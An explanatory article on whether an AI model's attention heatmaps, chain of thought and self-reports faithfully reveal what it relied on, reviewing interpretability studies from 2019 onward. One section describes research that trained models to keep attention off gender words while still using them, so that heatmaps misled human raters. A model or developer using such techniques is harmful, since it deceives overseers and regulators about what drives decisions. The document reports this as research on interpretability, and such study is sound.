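# Can an AI system's attention be read from what it shows?

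## What does it mean to read a system's attention from what it shows?

People who use an AI system see only what appears on the screen, which may include text, images, written reasoning or a heatmap of the words the system "attended to", and how quickly it appears. They use this to draw conclusions about what is happening inside the system. A user may take a long pause to mean that the question was hard, and a developer who sees the word "not" highlighted in a heatmap may conclude that the model took the negation into account. A *display* is anything an observer takes as a sign of what a system is doing, and a *readout* is a display or measurement that someone treats as evidence of an internal state.

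Guesses of this kind about people are hard to check. They are easier to check for AI systems because, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, an artificial neural network is a computer program, and researchers can record, replace and restore all its internal states. Knowing what to check requires a rough idea of how such a program produces text.

### How a transformer produces a token

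A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. The list that a layer computes for one token position is an *activation*. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per position, so the stack produces 131,072 numbers for each token.

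Every layer does two jobs in sequence. An attention step gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Both add their result to the existing list and overwrite nothing. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer $\ell$ at one position as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

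where $h_\ell$ is the activation after that layer and each $\Delta$ is the amount that one of the two steps adds.

The attention step has several parallel parts called heads. In each head, the current position produces a *query*, and every position up to and including it produces a *key*. Queries and keys are short lists of numbers computed from activations. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the *attention weight* on that position. The head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight, and the weights add up to one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "A scared, winged creature". The model uses the activation at "creature" to predict the next word, presumably a verb. Attention heads can bring in what the model has computed at "scared" and "winged", which makes some verbs likelier than others.

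A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, and the analysis in *Sightline* (2026) relies on this fact. (Some hybrid models have an additional kind of layer that does this too.) So information travels through a transformer along two axes, up through the layers at a single position and across positions through the attention heads. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares these axes to highways.

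After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the activation $h_L$, and $W_U$ is a grid of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying by it gives every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. That completes one *forward pass*. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end.

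The reader sees the chosen token but not the runners-up, their probabilities or the 131,072 numbers behind the choice. Some of the hidden information is kept, though. The software usually stores the keys and the copyable content of each earlier position, and later positions use them. The visible text is therefore only one of two things that a transformer carries forward from one token to the next.

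### Two meanings of one word

In this account, "attention" names a computation, and the attention weights are the numbers it computes. The word means something else in ordinary speech and in most of psychology. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In this functional sense, an AI system's attention is the content the system prioritizes in its processing, whatever the mechanism.

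The two senses are easy to confuse, partly because the weights look like shares of concentration. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review comparing people with transformers, argues that because the weights sum to one and are larger for some inputs than others, the model focuses on some inputs more than others, as people concentrate on some and neglect the rest. The comparison has some basis. The attention mechanisms that machine translation programs used in the mid-2010s did select afresh, for each output word, which parts of the source sentence to use, and Lindsay regards them as flexible and context-dependent in the way biological attention is.

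But Lindsay finds less in common between biological attention and the self-attention of transformers. Self-attention lets the words of a text affect one another's encoding, with no obvious signal about the task's needs to guide selection. Lindsay suggests that its closest psychological analogue may be priming, in which an earlier stimulus changes how a person processes a later one. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026) review comparisons of model attention with human eye movements in *Through the Looking Glass*, and call the analogy "cognitively hazardous if taken literally". Laubrock lists "attention" among the false friends between psychology and machine learning, and reserves the word for the transformer mechanism.

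The arithmetic above also distinguishes the two senses of attention. Each attention weight belongs to one head, in one layer, at one position, and a model has a great many of them for every token. The feed-forward steps, which do much of the processing, have no attention weights. Priority in the functional sense is a property of the whole computation. The weights may often track it, but that needs evidence.

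### When the visible sign and the process come apart

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Where a person looks is often a good sign of what they are attending to. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes *overt* orienting as the kind an onlooker can observe, in which the eyes and perhaps the head turn toward something. In *covert* orienting, attention shifts while the eyes and head stay still. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz convinced himself that covert orienting exists by building a dark wooden box and looking into it through two pinholes. He held his gaze fixed, directed his attention to one region, and lit the interior for an instant with a spark. He could make out the objects in that region but could not recognise those elsewhere.

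Posner, Snyder and Davidson measured the effect in *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (1980). In one of their experiments, twelve volunteers pressed a key as soon as a letter appeared to the left or right of the centre of a screen. Beforehand they saw either an arrow, which pointed to the correct side on 80% of trials, or a plus sign, which gave no hint. They took 249 milliseconds on average when the letter appeared on the side they expected, 266 after the plus sign and 297 when it appeared on the other side. Compared with the plus sign, attending to the correct side therefore saved 17 milliseconds, and attending to the wrong side added 31. A cue about *which* letter was coming did not help, so the gain did not come from advance information in general.

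The experimenters told the volunteers to keep their eyes on the centre. In an earlier version of the task that tracked eye movements, the volunteers' eyes moved more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not alter the results. A camera pointed at their eyes would have recorded much the same thing whichever way they were attending. Lindsay stresses that in covert attention, the input to the visual system can be identical while its processing differs. Posner and colleagues found the difference by changing the cue, holding everything else constant and measuring the effect.

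Even when gaze moves, it does not reflect attention alone. Velichkovsky and colleagues describe it as a behavioural consequence of several interacting processes, including visual acuity, control of the eye muscles and the demands of the task. The comparison with a language model is limited, since a model has no eyes, but its text is related to its processing somewhat as gaze is related to a person's attention. The two usually go together, but the text can stay the same while the processing changes.

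### What observers have to go on

Five displays are in common use.

| Display | What the observer gets | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The answer, as text or an image | The model |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning text that the model writes before its answer | The model, through the same token loop |
| Self-report | The model's reply to a question about its own processing | The model, through the same token loop |
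| Heatmap | Colours laid over words or parts of an image | Separate software, working from numbers recorded inside the model |
| Speed and length | The pace of the text, its pauses, the number of tokens | For length, the model; for speed, the model together with its hardware, its load and the interface |

A language model's chain of thought and self-reports are part of its output. When a model writes "I concentrated on the second paragraph", it generates the sentence one probable token at a time, as it would a sentence about the weather. The model's computation produces the sentence, but the sentence is not a record of that computation, so experiments are needed to determine whether it is accurate.

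People choose what goes into a heatmap, even though it looks more like a direct view of the machinery. To obtain the attention weights, *Sightline* reruns the model on a recorded exchange, feeding in the tokens of the original answer so that each position has the same text before it as in the first run. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how models accumulate evidence from a series of letters, also needed a second run whenever the software serving the model returned no weights. It recorded five layers per model. Its maps of single games include only the heads that put the most weight on the letters, 15 in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. This choice makes sense because heads specialise, and an average over all of them would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other purposes. The researchers also chose the heads on separate data and pooled all the recorded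 heads for comparison. A team with a different question could reasonably keep other heads and draw a different picture of the same run.

### Three tests for a readout

A very small case shows why even perfect knowledge of a system's output can leave its inner working open. Two programs each receive one bit (a 0 or a 1) per step and display one bit per step. The first follows a toy model from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). It holds two bits in memory, $x$ and $y$, displays $x$, and updates both when the input $u$ arrives:

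$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory $(x, y)$ goes from (0,0) to (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) and then (0,1). After one more step, $x$ is 1 whatever the input. The display shows 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

The second program stores a table instead of $x$ and $y$. The table has one row for every possible sequence of inputs so far, and each row holds the bit to display. After ten inputs it needs 1,024 rows for that step alone. If a programmer fills in the table by copying the first program's answers, the two displays agree on every input sequence the table covers. An observer who infers that the program keeps two running values will be right about the first program and wrong about the second, and watching for longer will not help.

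Neural networks can be in the same position. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network of four units that feed back into one another with a chain that runs in only one direction. At a chosen delay, their outputs have identical probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four.

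Researchers call a display *faithful* when it reflects the factors that actually produced the result. Three questions help to decide whether a display is faithful.

A readout of a process should change when the process changes. The output of the two programs fails this test, because swapping one program for the other leaves the display the same. Laubrock found a less artificial failure when asking six language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Anyone who took the answers as a readout would have concluded that the models did not register the difference.

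To test whether changing what the readout shows changes the result, we need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or an activation. In the first program, forcing $y$ from 1 to 0 after the first input changes the display to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, with every second bit flipped from the third onward. Overwriting one row of the table changes a single answer to a single input sequence and leaves later answers as they were. A probe alone cannot settle whether the readout affects the result, because it shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it.

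Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares the worrying case to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say, showed "Soccer" before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern and left everything else alone, Claude answered rugby. If the pattern had only tracked the answer, as a scoreboard does, replacing it would not have changed the answer. However, Laubrock notes that changing an activation can alter the output by a route other than the one the researcher had in mind.

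A readout can leave out things that matter. In the first program, a readout of $y$ alone determines the next bit on the display but not the one after it, which depends on $x$. The patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. With those patterns removed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. The readout passed the intervention test on the first two tasks but missed the relevant processing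 on the third.

More data does not always fill such a gap. *Same behavior, different mechanism* includes networks in which some units are hidden from the recording. In these networks, the recordings depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, so two networks with different hidden units but the same product yield the same data, however long the recording runs.

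## Do attention heatmaps show what a model relied on?

A heatmap of attention weights is arguably a more direct look inside a model than the other displays, because its colours come from numbers the model used to produce its answer. Many researchers treated it that way. A 2016 paper by Li and colleagues called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quoted this as a common view in the field and then tested it. The results started an argument that has now run for seven years, much of which depends on what a model does with a weight after computing it.

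### From weights to colours

Besides a query and a key, every position produces a *value*, the list of numbers that a head can copy from it. For one head, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output that the head then produces at $i$, are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and the key match, and dividing it by the square root of their length $d$ keeps it in a manageable range. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The output $y_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$.

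The weights of one head form a grid, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its positions can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones because it analyses text and does not write it. A text of 122 tokens therefore gives 144 grids of 122 by 122 weights, or more than two million numbers, while a heatmap of the text shows only one colour per token.

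A heatmap shows only some of a model's attention weights, so someone has to choose which to keep. For text classifiers, the usual choice is one row of each head's grid, the row for a marker at the start of the text. The classifier takes that marker's final activation as its input. The software then combines the heads, either by averaging their weights or by taking the largest weight that any head gives to each token. Averaging can hide a word that a single head depends on, and taking the largest can highlight a word that only one unimportant head weights heavily. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares seven heatmaps of one text, each made by a different method to explain a sentiment classifier's prediction. All seven marked "questionable" as important, but both maps made from attention weights ranked "popular" highest, which none of the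 other five did.

Some published "attention maps" contain no attention weights, so readers need to know which numbers a heatmap's colours stand for. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) studied how a French model tells news articles from opinion pieces. They made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the model's output layer by layer, working backwards through the network.

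### A large weight on an almost empty vector

Even when the colours are attention weights, a weight measures only what fraction of a value the head takes, not how large that value is. Suppose a head processes the three-token review "Utterly dull." and its query matches the three keys with scores of 0, 1 and 2, already divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Let the values be vectors of two numbers.

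| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Length of value | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterly | 0 | 0.090 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.45 |
| dull | 1 | 0.245 | (8, 6) | 10 | 2.45 |
| . | 2 | 0.665 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The head's output is the sum of the three weighted values, about (2.25, 1.86). The full stop has two thirds of the weight, so a heatmap would show it in the darkest colour, but it supplies about 1% of the sum. Nearly all the rest comes from "dull".

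The full stop carries almost no content, but it still affects the head's output. The weights must add up to one, so any weight on the full stop reduces the weight on the other two tokens. If we delete the full stop, the weights on "Utterly" and "dull" rise to 0.27 and 0.73, and the head's output vector becomes about three times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern throughout BERT. They ran 992 extracts from Wikipedia through the model and compared the weights with the product in the last column of the table. Their vectors also include the transformation that each head applies to its output. Judged by weight alone, BERT seemed to concentrate on full stops, commas and the special markers that open a text and separate its parts, but these tokens contributed little when judged by the product. For the separating marker,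 the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to apply to shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

Earlier researchers found that changing the weights on the separating marker made no difference to BERT's guesses at missing words. They suggested that a head puts its weight there when it has nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors fit that account. Researchers now call such positions *attention sinks*. A sink appears as a bright spot on a heatmap, and often means the head is doing very little.

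Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while rarity had almost no relation to weight (0.06). In a system that translates German into English, earlier attempts to match German words with English ones from the weights alone had given noisy results. Using weight and length together made the matches more accurate. So attention did contain the information people had hoped to find in it, but the weights captured only part of it.

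### Layers mix the words before the weights apply

A heatmap shows each attention weight on a word, but the head applied that weight to the activation at the word's position. In the first layer, that activation mostly represents the word itself. After one attention step, the activation at "dull" already includes some information from "Utterly", and by the twelfth layer of BERT each activation can hold information from the whole text. A dark colour on "dull" in the last layer therefore means that the head drew on the information held at that position, which may come from other words too. Identifying that information requires tools that read activations.

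One repair is attention rollout, which multiplies the weight grids of successive layers together to trace the flow of attention back to the original words. It leaves out the values and the feed-forward steps. Testing it requires a measure of influence that doesn't depend on attention. The simplest is *leave-one-out*, which deletes one word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to every token in two sets of film reviews, using BERT. Rollout's scores had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, at 0.08 on one set and 0.04 on the other.

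Other parts of a network can make up for attention weights that contain almost no information. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Wen and others in which ordinary training produced transformers that were still highly accurate even though the attention in one layer was nearly random.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace mostly used BiLSTMs and tested no transformers. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that works through a text word by word in both directions, keeping a running summary, and they placed a single attention step on top. Their tasks ranged from film reviews to hospital records. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

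They compared attention's ranking of words with the rankings from leave-one-out and the *gradient*, which is how steeply the output changes when the numbers representing a word change very slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, attention's average agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, agreement with gradients fell to around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

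Jain and Wallace also ran a much simpler network, in which each vector depends on only one word. Agreement between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that mixing is a main cause of the weaker agreement in the original network, since the simpler one cannot mix words before the weights apply.

Jain and Wallace tested whether other attention weights would change a trained network's prediction by replacing only those weights. Shuffling them at random often changed the output very little. For each text, they then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review containing the words "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was", and the network's score stayed at 0.01, meaning it was still nearly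 certain that the review was negative. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, so a heatmap highlighting either one is misleading. Records of diabetic patients were an exception, because a few words determine that diagnosis, and moving the weights off them did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the overwritten weights. Jain and Wallace had set these weights directly for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so no trained network had produced them. Film reviews in that collection average 179 tokens, so the search had about 179 weights to adjust and only one score to hold steady, which made its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the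 first one false unless someone claims that attention gives the only explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. In one, they forced all the attention weights to be equal and measured how much the network's performance fell. On news stories, its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network doesn't need its attention weights for a task, the fact that shuffling them changes nothing doesn't show anything about networks that do need them, so they dropped the news datasets from the rest of their study.

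In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights hold information that is useful outside the network that produced them. They built a plain network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and imposed attention weights on it. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights taken from the BiLSTM. The order was the same on the other three datasets they kept.

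Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which they had criticized, with a complete second network, trained to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though less dramatically than the earlier search had. On the film reviews, one such network's weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score of 0.906 was as good as the original's. When they imposed weights from such networks on the plain word-by-word network, it did badly on three of the four datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.700, against 0.905 with the ordinary weights.

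So a model can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, but ordinary training tends to settle on weights that mark useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A *plausible* explanation is one that makes sense to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They thought their own findings should make anyone who wants a faithful explanation hesitate.

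### Training a model to show the wrong words

Wiegreffe and Pinter had pushed weights away from wherever they had been. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, pushed them off particular words, the ones a dishonest developer would want to keep out of sight. Take a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and let $A$ be the share of attention that falls on them. During training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

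$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for a model that puts 90% of its attention on forbidden words and 0.001 for one that puts 1% there. The penalty does not discourage the model from *using* the words.

In one task, the model had to tell whether a biography described a man or a woman, and the researchers had assigned the labels from the pronouns alone. BERT put 81% of its attention on the pronouns and got every case right. After training with the penalty, it put less than 0.001% there and got 99.9% right. BERT without access to the pronouns got 72.8% right, so the penalized model was clearly still using them.

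In a second task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data that the researchers had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. The researchers showed three graduate students the models' predictions, with words highlighted according to attention, and asked whether gender had influenced each one. The students said yes for 66% of predictions from the model with ordinary attention and for none from the model with manipulated attention, although the two models were about equally accurate and both relied on gender. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The manipulated maps scored 2.67 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three raters is a tiny sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

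The models had learned ways around the penalty. BiLSTMs moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention step, so they still got over 99% of cases right when the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The simplest model can't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the vectors of the penalised words much longer, so that even a tiny weight let their information through. The same model trained from different random starting points could learn different workarounds.

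The penalty greatly reduced the smaller models' accuracy on a sentiment task where nearly half the words were forbidden, and only BERT kept its performance. Normal training doesn't include this penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps are this misleading. But it does show that a regulator who accepts a heatmap as evidence that a hiring system ignores gender is trusting the developer's account of the training.

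### Weights have no minus sign

The 2019 exchanges were about how important a word is, and left aside whether it counts for or against the model's answer. Softmax weights are never negative, so a map of raw weights can shade a word that counts against the answer as darkly as one that counts for it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classed the review as negative, and raw attention gave both phrases the same kind of highlight.

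Their test removes the input with the largest weight and checks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the input supported the answer, confidence should drop. If confidence rises, the input counted against the answer, and the heatmap is misleading. Removing a word produces a text unlike those the model trained on, which can distort the result, so they removed inputs in three different ways and averaged the results.

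For raw attention, the top input failed this test in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign still cut them by a third or more. Failures became more common as the researchers added layers. Some failures may come from sinks like the full stop above, which reduce the other words' influence but don't themselves count against the answer, because the test can't distinguish them from inputs that do.

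Standard measures had missed the problem because they remove a large share of the highlighted words at once, so one misleading word at the top has little effect on the average. Raw attention could score fairly well on them while failing Liu and colleagues' test four times in ten. Readers of a heatmap look at the darkest word first, so that word most needs checking.

### Gradients and perturbations as yardsticks

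Critics of attention kept comparing it with two families of method. Gradient methods ask how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Perturbation methods remove or replace words and watch the output, as leave-one-out does. LIME, a popular perturbation method, blanks out many random sets of words and then fits a simple formula with one coefficient per word to the results. Lopardo and colleagues worked out mathematically what these methods measure on a small attention classifier with a single layer. For a single head and a word that appears once, the LIME coefficient is approximately

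$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot (\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights of the final output layer, and $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the attention weight and the value that a blank in the same place would have had.

The formula explains much of the earlier trouble. It includes the attention weight $\alpha_t$, which is why attention agrees with LIME to some extent. But $\alpha_t$ is multiplied by the value $v_t$, and the output layer $w$ then determines the sign of the product. If $w \cdot v_t$ is zero, the size of $\alpha_t$ makes no difference. The gradient has a different formula, but it also multiplies the attention weight by other quantities. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradient-based explanations both offer more insight than the weights alone. Their derivation covers one layer and is accurate only for fairly long texts, and they warn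 that errors may build up in deeper networks.

However, the yardsticks also have problems. You et al. compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT. Integrated gradients, a well-known refinement of the gradient, had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 with leave-one-out on the two sets of film reviews, no better than attention rollout. The better of two variants of relevance propagation reached 0.52 on the first set and 0.26 on the second.

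They also show how relevance propagation can go wrong, using the product of 2, 3 and 4. In this example, the method splits credit for the answer, 24, equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The explanation depends on the order of the multiplications, even though the function and the answer are the same. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

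This somewhat weakens Jain and Wallace's first finding. Weak agreement between attention and gradients is evidence against attention only if the gradients are right, and on a transformer they may not be. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the measures they compared attention with were not ground truth. This problem does not affect the evidence from interventions on the input or the weights.

Even a perfect yardstick of this kind would have a limit. A heatmap gives each word one score, as do LIME and most similar methods. To predict from these scores how the output will change, a user has to assume that they add up. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024, journal version 2025), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove that no single-layer transformer works this way, apart from trivial cases such as a model that ignores everything after the first token. Suppose a model is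 given the review "great", then "great great", then "great great great". If the scores added up, the total would rise with each repetition. But an attention head takes a weighted average of the words' values, which are identical here, so the average stays the same and so does the model's output.

The proof leaves out the information about word order that real transformers receive, but Leemann and colleagues' experiments suggest that practical models behave the same way. They propose giving each token two scores instead of one. The *value* is the token's effect on its own, and the *importance* is how heavily it counts when other tokens are present. The full stop in "Utterly dull." would get high importance and a value near zero, and a single colour can't show both. The proof rules out reading the scores in a one-score map as exact amounts, though they may still rank words sensibly.

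### Attention as one ingredient

Defenders of attention have also moved toward cleaning up the weights before using them. If two tokens have identical values, a head can divide its weight between them in any way without changing its output, so the raw weights contain detail that has no effect. Critics had used facts like this to argue formally that attention cannot explain anything. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reply that those arguments are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which keeps only the part of the weights that has an effect, and report that it plays a causal role in the model's predictions on language tasks that depend on context. Their claim is limited to tasks and models of that kind.

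*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses attention weights as input to an explanation method. The method builds on Shapley values, a game-theory approach to dividing a joint payoff fairly among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Here the players are words. SHAP, the standard tool of this sort, blanks out many combinations of words and runs the model on each. This method instead uses the attention weights and their gradients, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

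To test the rankings, they kept only the 20% of words that each method rated most important and measured how often the model still gave its original answer, again with an F1 score.

| How the method ranks words | Film sentences | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, summed over all heads and layers | 0.581 | 0.535 | 0.849 |
| Weights in the opening marker's row only | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.897 |
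| The same row, with weights multiplied by gradients | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.928 |
| SHAP | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.929 |

Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from using the marker's row of the grid, which feeds the classifier, and from adding gradients, which give the direction and strength of each weight's effect. Together, these bring a method that needs little computation close to SHAP. The game theory adds less because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the Shapley calculation only rescales its inputs for the two methods that use the marker's row.

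### What both sides now accept

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a prediction may have several adequate explanations, and that attention works better as an explanation in simple networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that alternative weights exist and that attention should not be expected to give the one true account of a decision. Since then, Liu and colleagues have written that the failures of attention-based explanations do not make them meaningless, while Eggen and colleagues, who want to use attention, say that the weights alone do not give faithful scores. Hardly anyone in this literature still defends using the raw weights alone to determine what a model relied on, and the critics do not say that the weights are noise.

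Researchers also broadly agree that the task matters. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Bibal and others, which found that attention works better as an explanation on some language tasks than on others. It does well on grammar, for example, because particular heads follow grammatical relations. The remaining disagreement is about whether weights that have been cleaned, combined with gradients and checked still count as an attention explanation, and the answer matters little.

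Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and still found conflicting views on whether attention weights are faithful. They sort the methods into visualising attention, probing it for linguistic knowledge, and intervening on the model's internals. Caution is needed because most of the experiments described here used classifiers that are small by today's standards and give a single label. A chatbot that writes a 500-token answer has a different set of attention grids for every token, so there are many more maps to choose from and more chances to pick one that happens to look right.

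In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so a token that gets zero weight from every other position, in every head of every layer, cannot affect the model's computation at those positions. The softmax never produces an exact zero by itself, so a researcher has to impose one by blocking the token and running the model again. The evidence then comes from the intervention rather than the heatmap.

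## Does a model that describes or makes images look where its heatmap says?

Attention maps over images are easier to believe than maps over text, because anyone can see when a patch of colour covers the dog as the model writes "dog". But the map and the word come from the same run of the model, so their match does not show that the model wrote "dog" because of information it took from that part of the image.

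### From image to tokens to map

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) describes its three usual parts. A vision encoder turns the image, cut into a grid of small square patches, into lists of numbers. A connecting network converts those lists into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model then processes image and word tokens in one sequence, so its attention heads can draw on a patch just as they draw on a word. The vision encoder is usually a transformer too, so a patch's token may already hold information from elsewhere in the image.

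Researchers say that a head "looks at" a region when it puts attention weight on the patches there. To draw a map for one generated word, software takes the weights that the current position $t$ gives to each patch $j$ and averages them over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers:

$$m_t(j) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

It then puts each number back in its patch's place on the grid and colours the image accordingly. The sum of $m_t(j)$ over all the patches is the share of attention the whole image receives at that step.

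Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found isolated bright patches in raw heatmaps, far from anything relevant and often where a texture or edge resembled the relevant part. When a patch scores more than ten times as high as all its neighbours, their software replaces its score with the neighbours' average, and then blurs the map. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found that these models' visual attention is consistently biased toward the border of the image. A bright area at the border may therefore have nothing to do with the question, and a clean map has probably been edited.

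### Heads that follow the description

Since heads specialise, Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, searched for the ones that look at whatever the model is describing at that moment. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, and gave it comic strips of six panels in a row, because the order of the panels is known. They asked about each panel in turn and recorded how much of each head's attention fell on each panel. If $A_{k,j}$ is the share that falls on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, then

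$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head that puts all its weight on the panel in question scores 1. A head that always puts all its weight on the first panel scores 1/6, and a head that ignores the image scores near zero. Gandikota and Bau kept the 100 highest-scoring heads, which they call gaze heads. Most of them are in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

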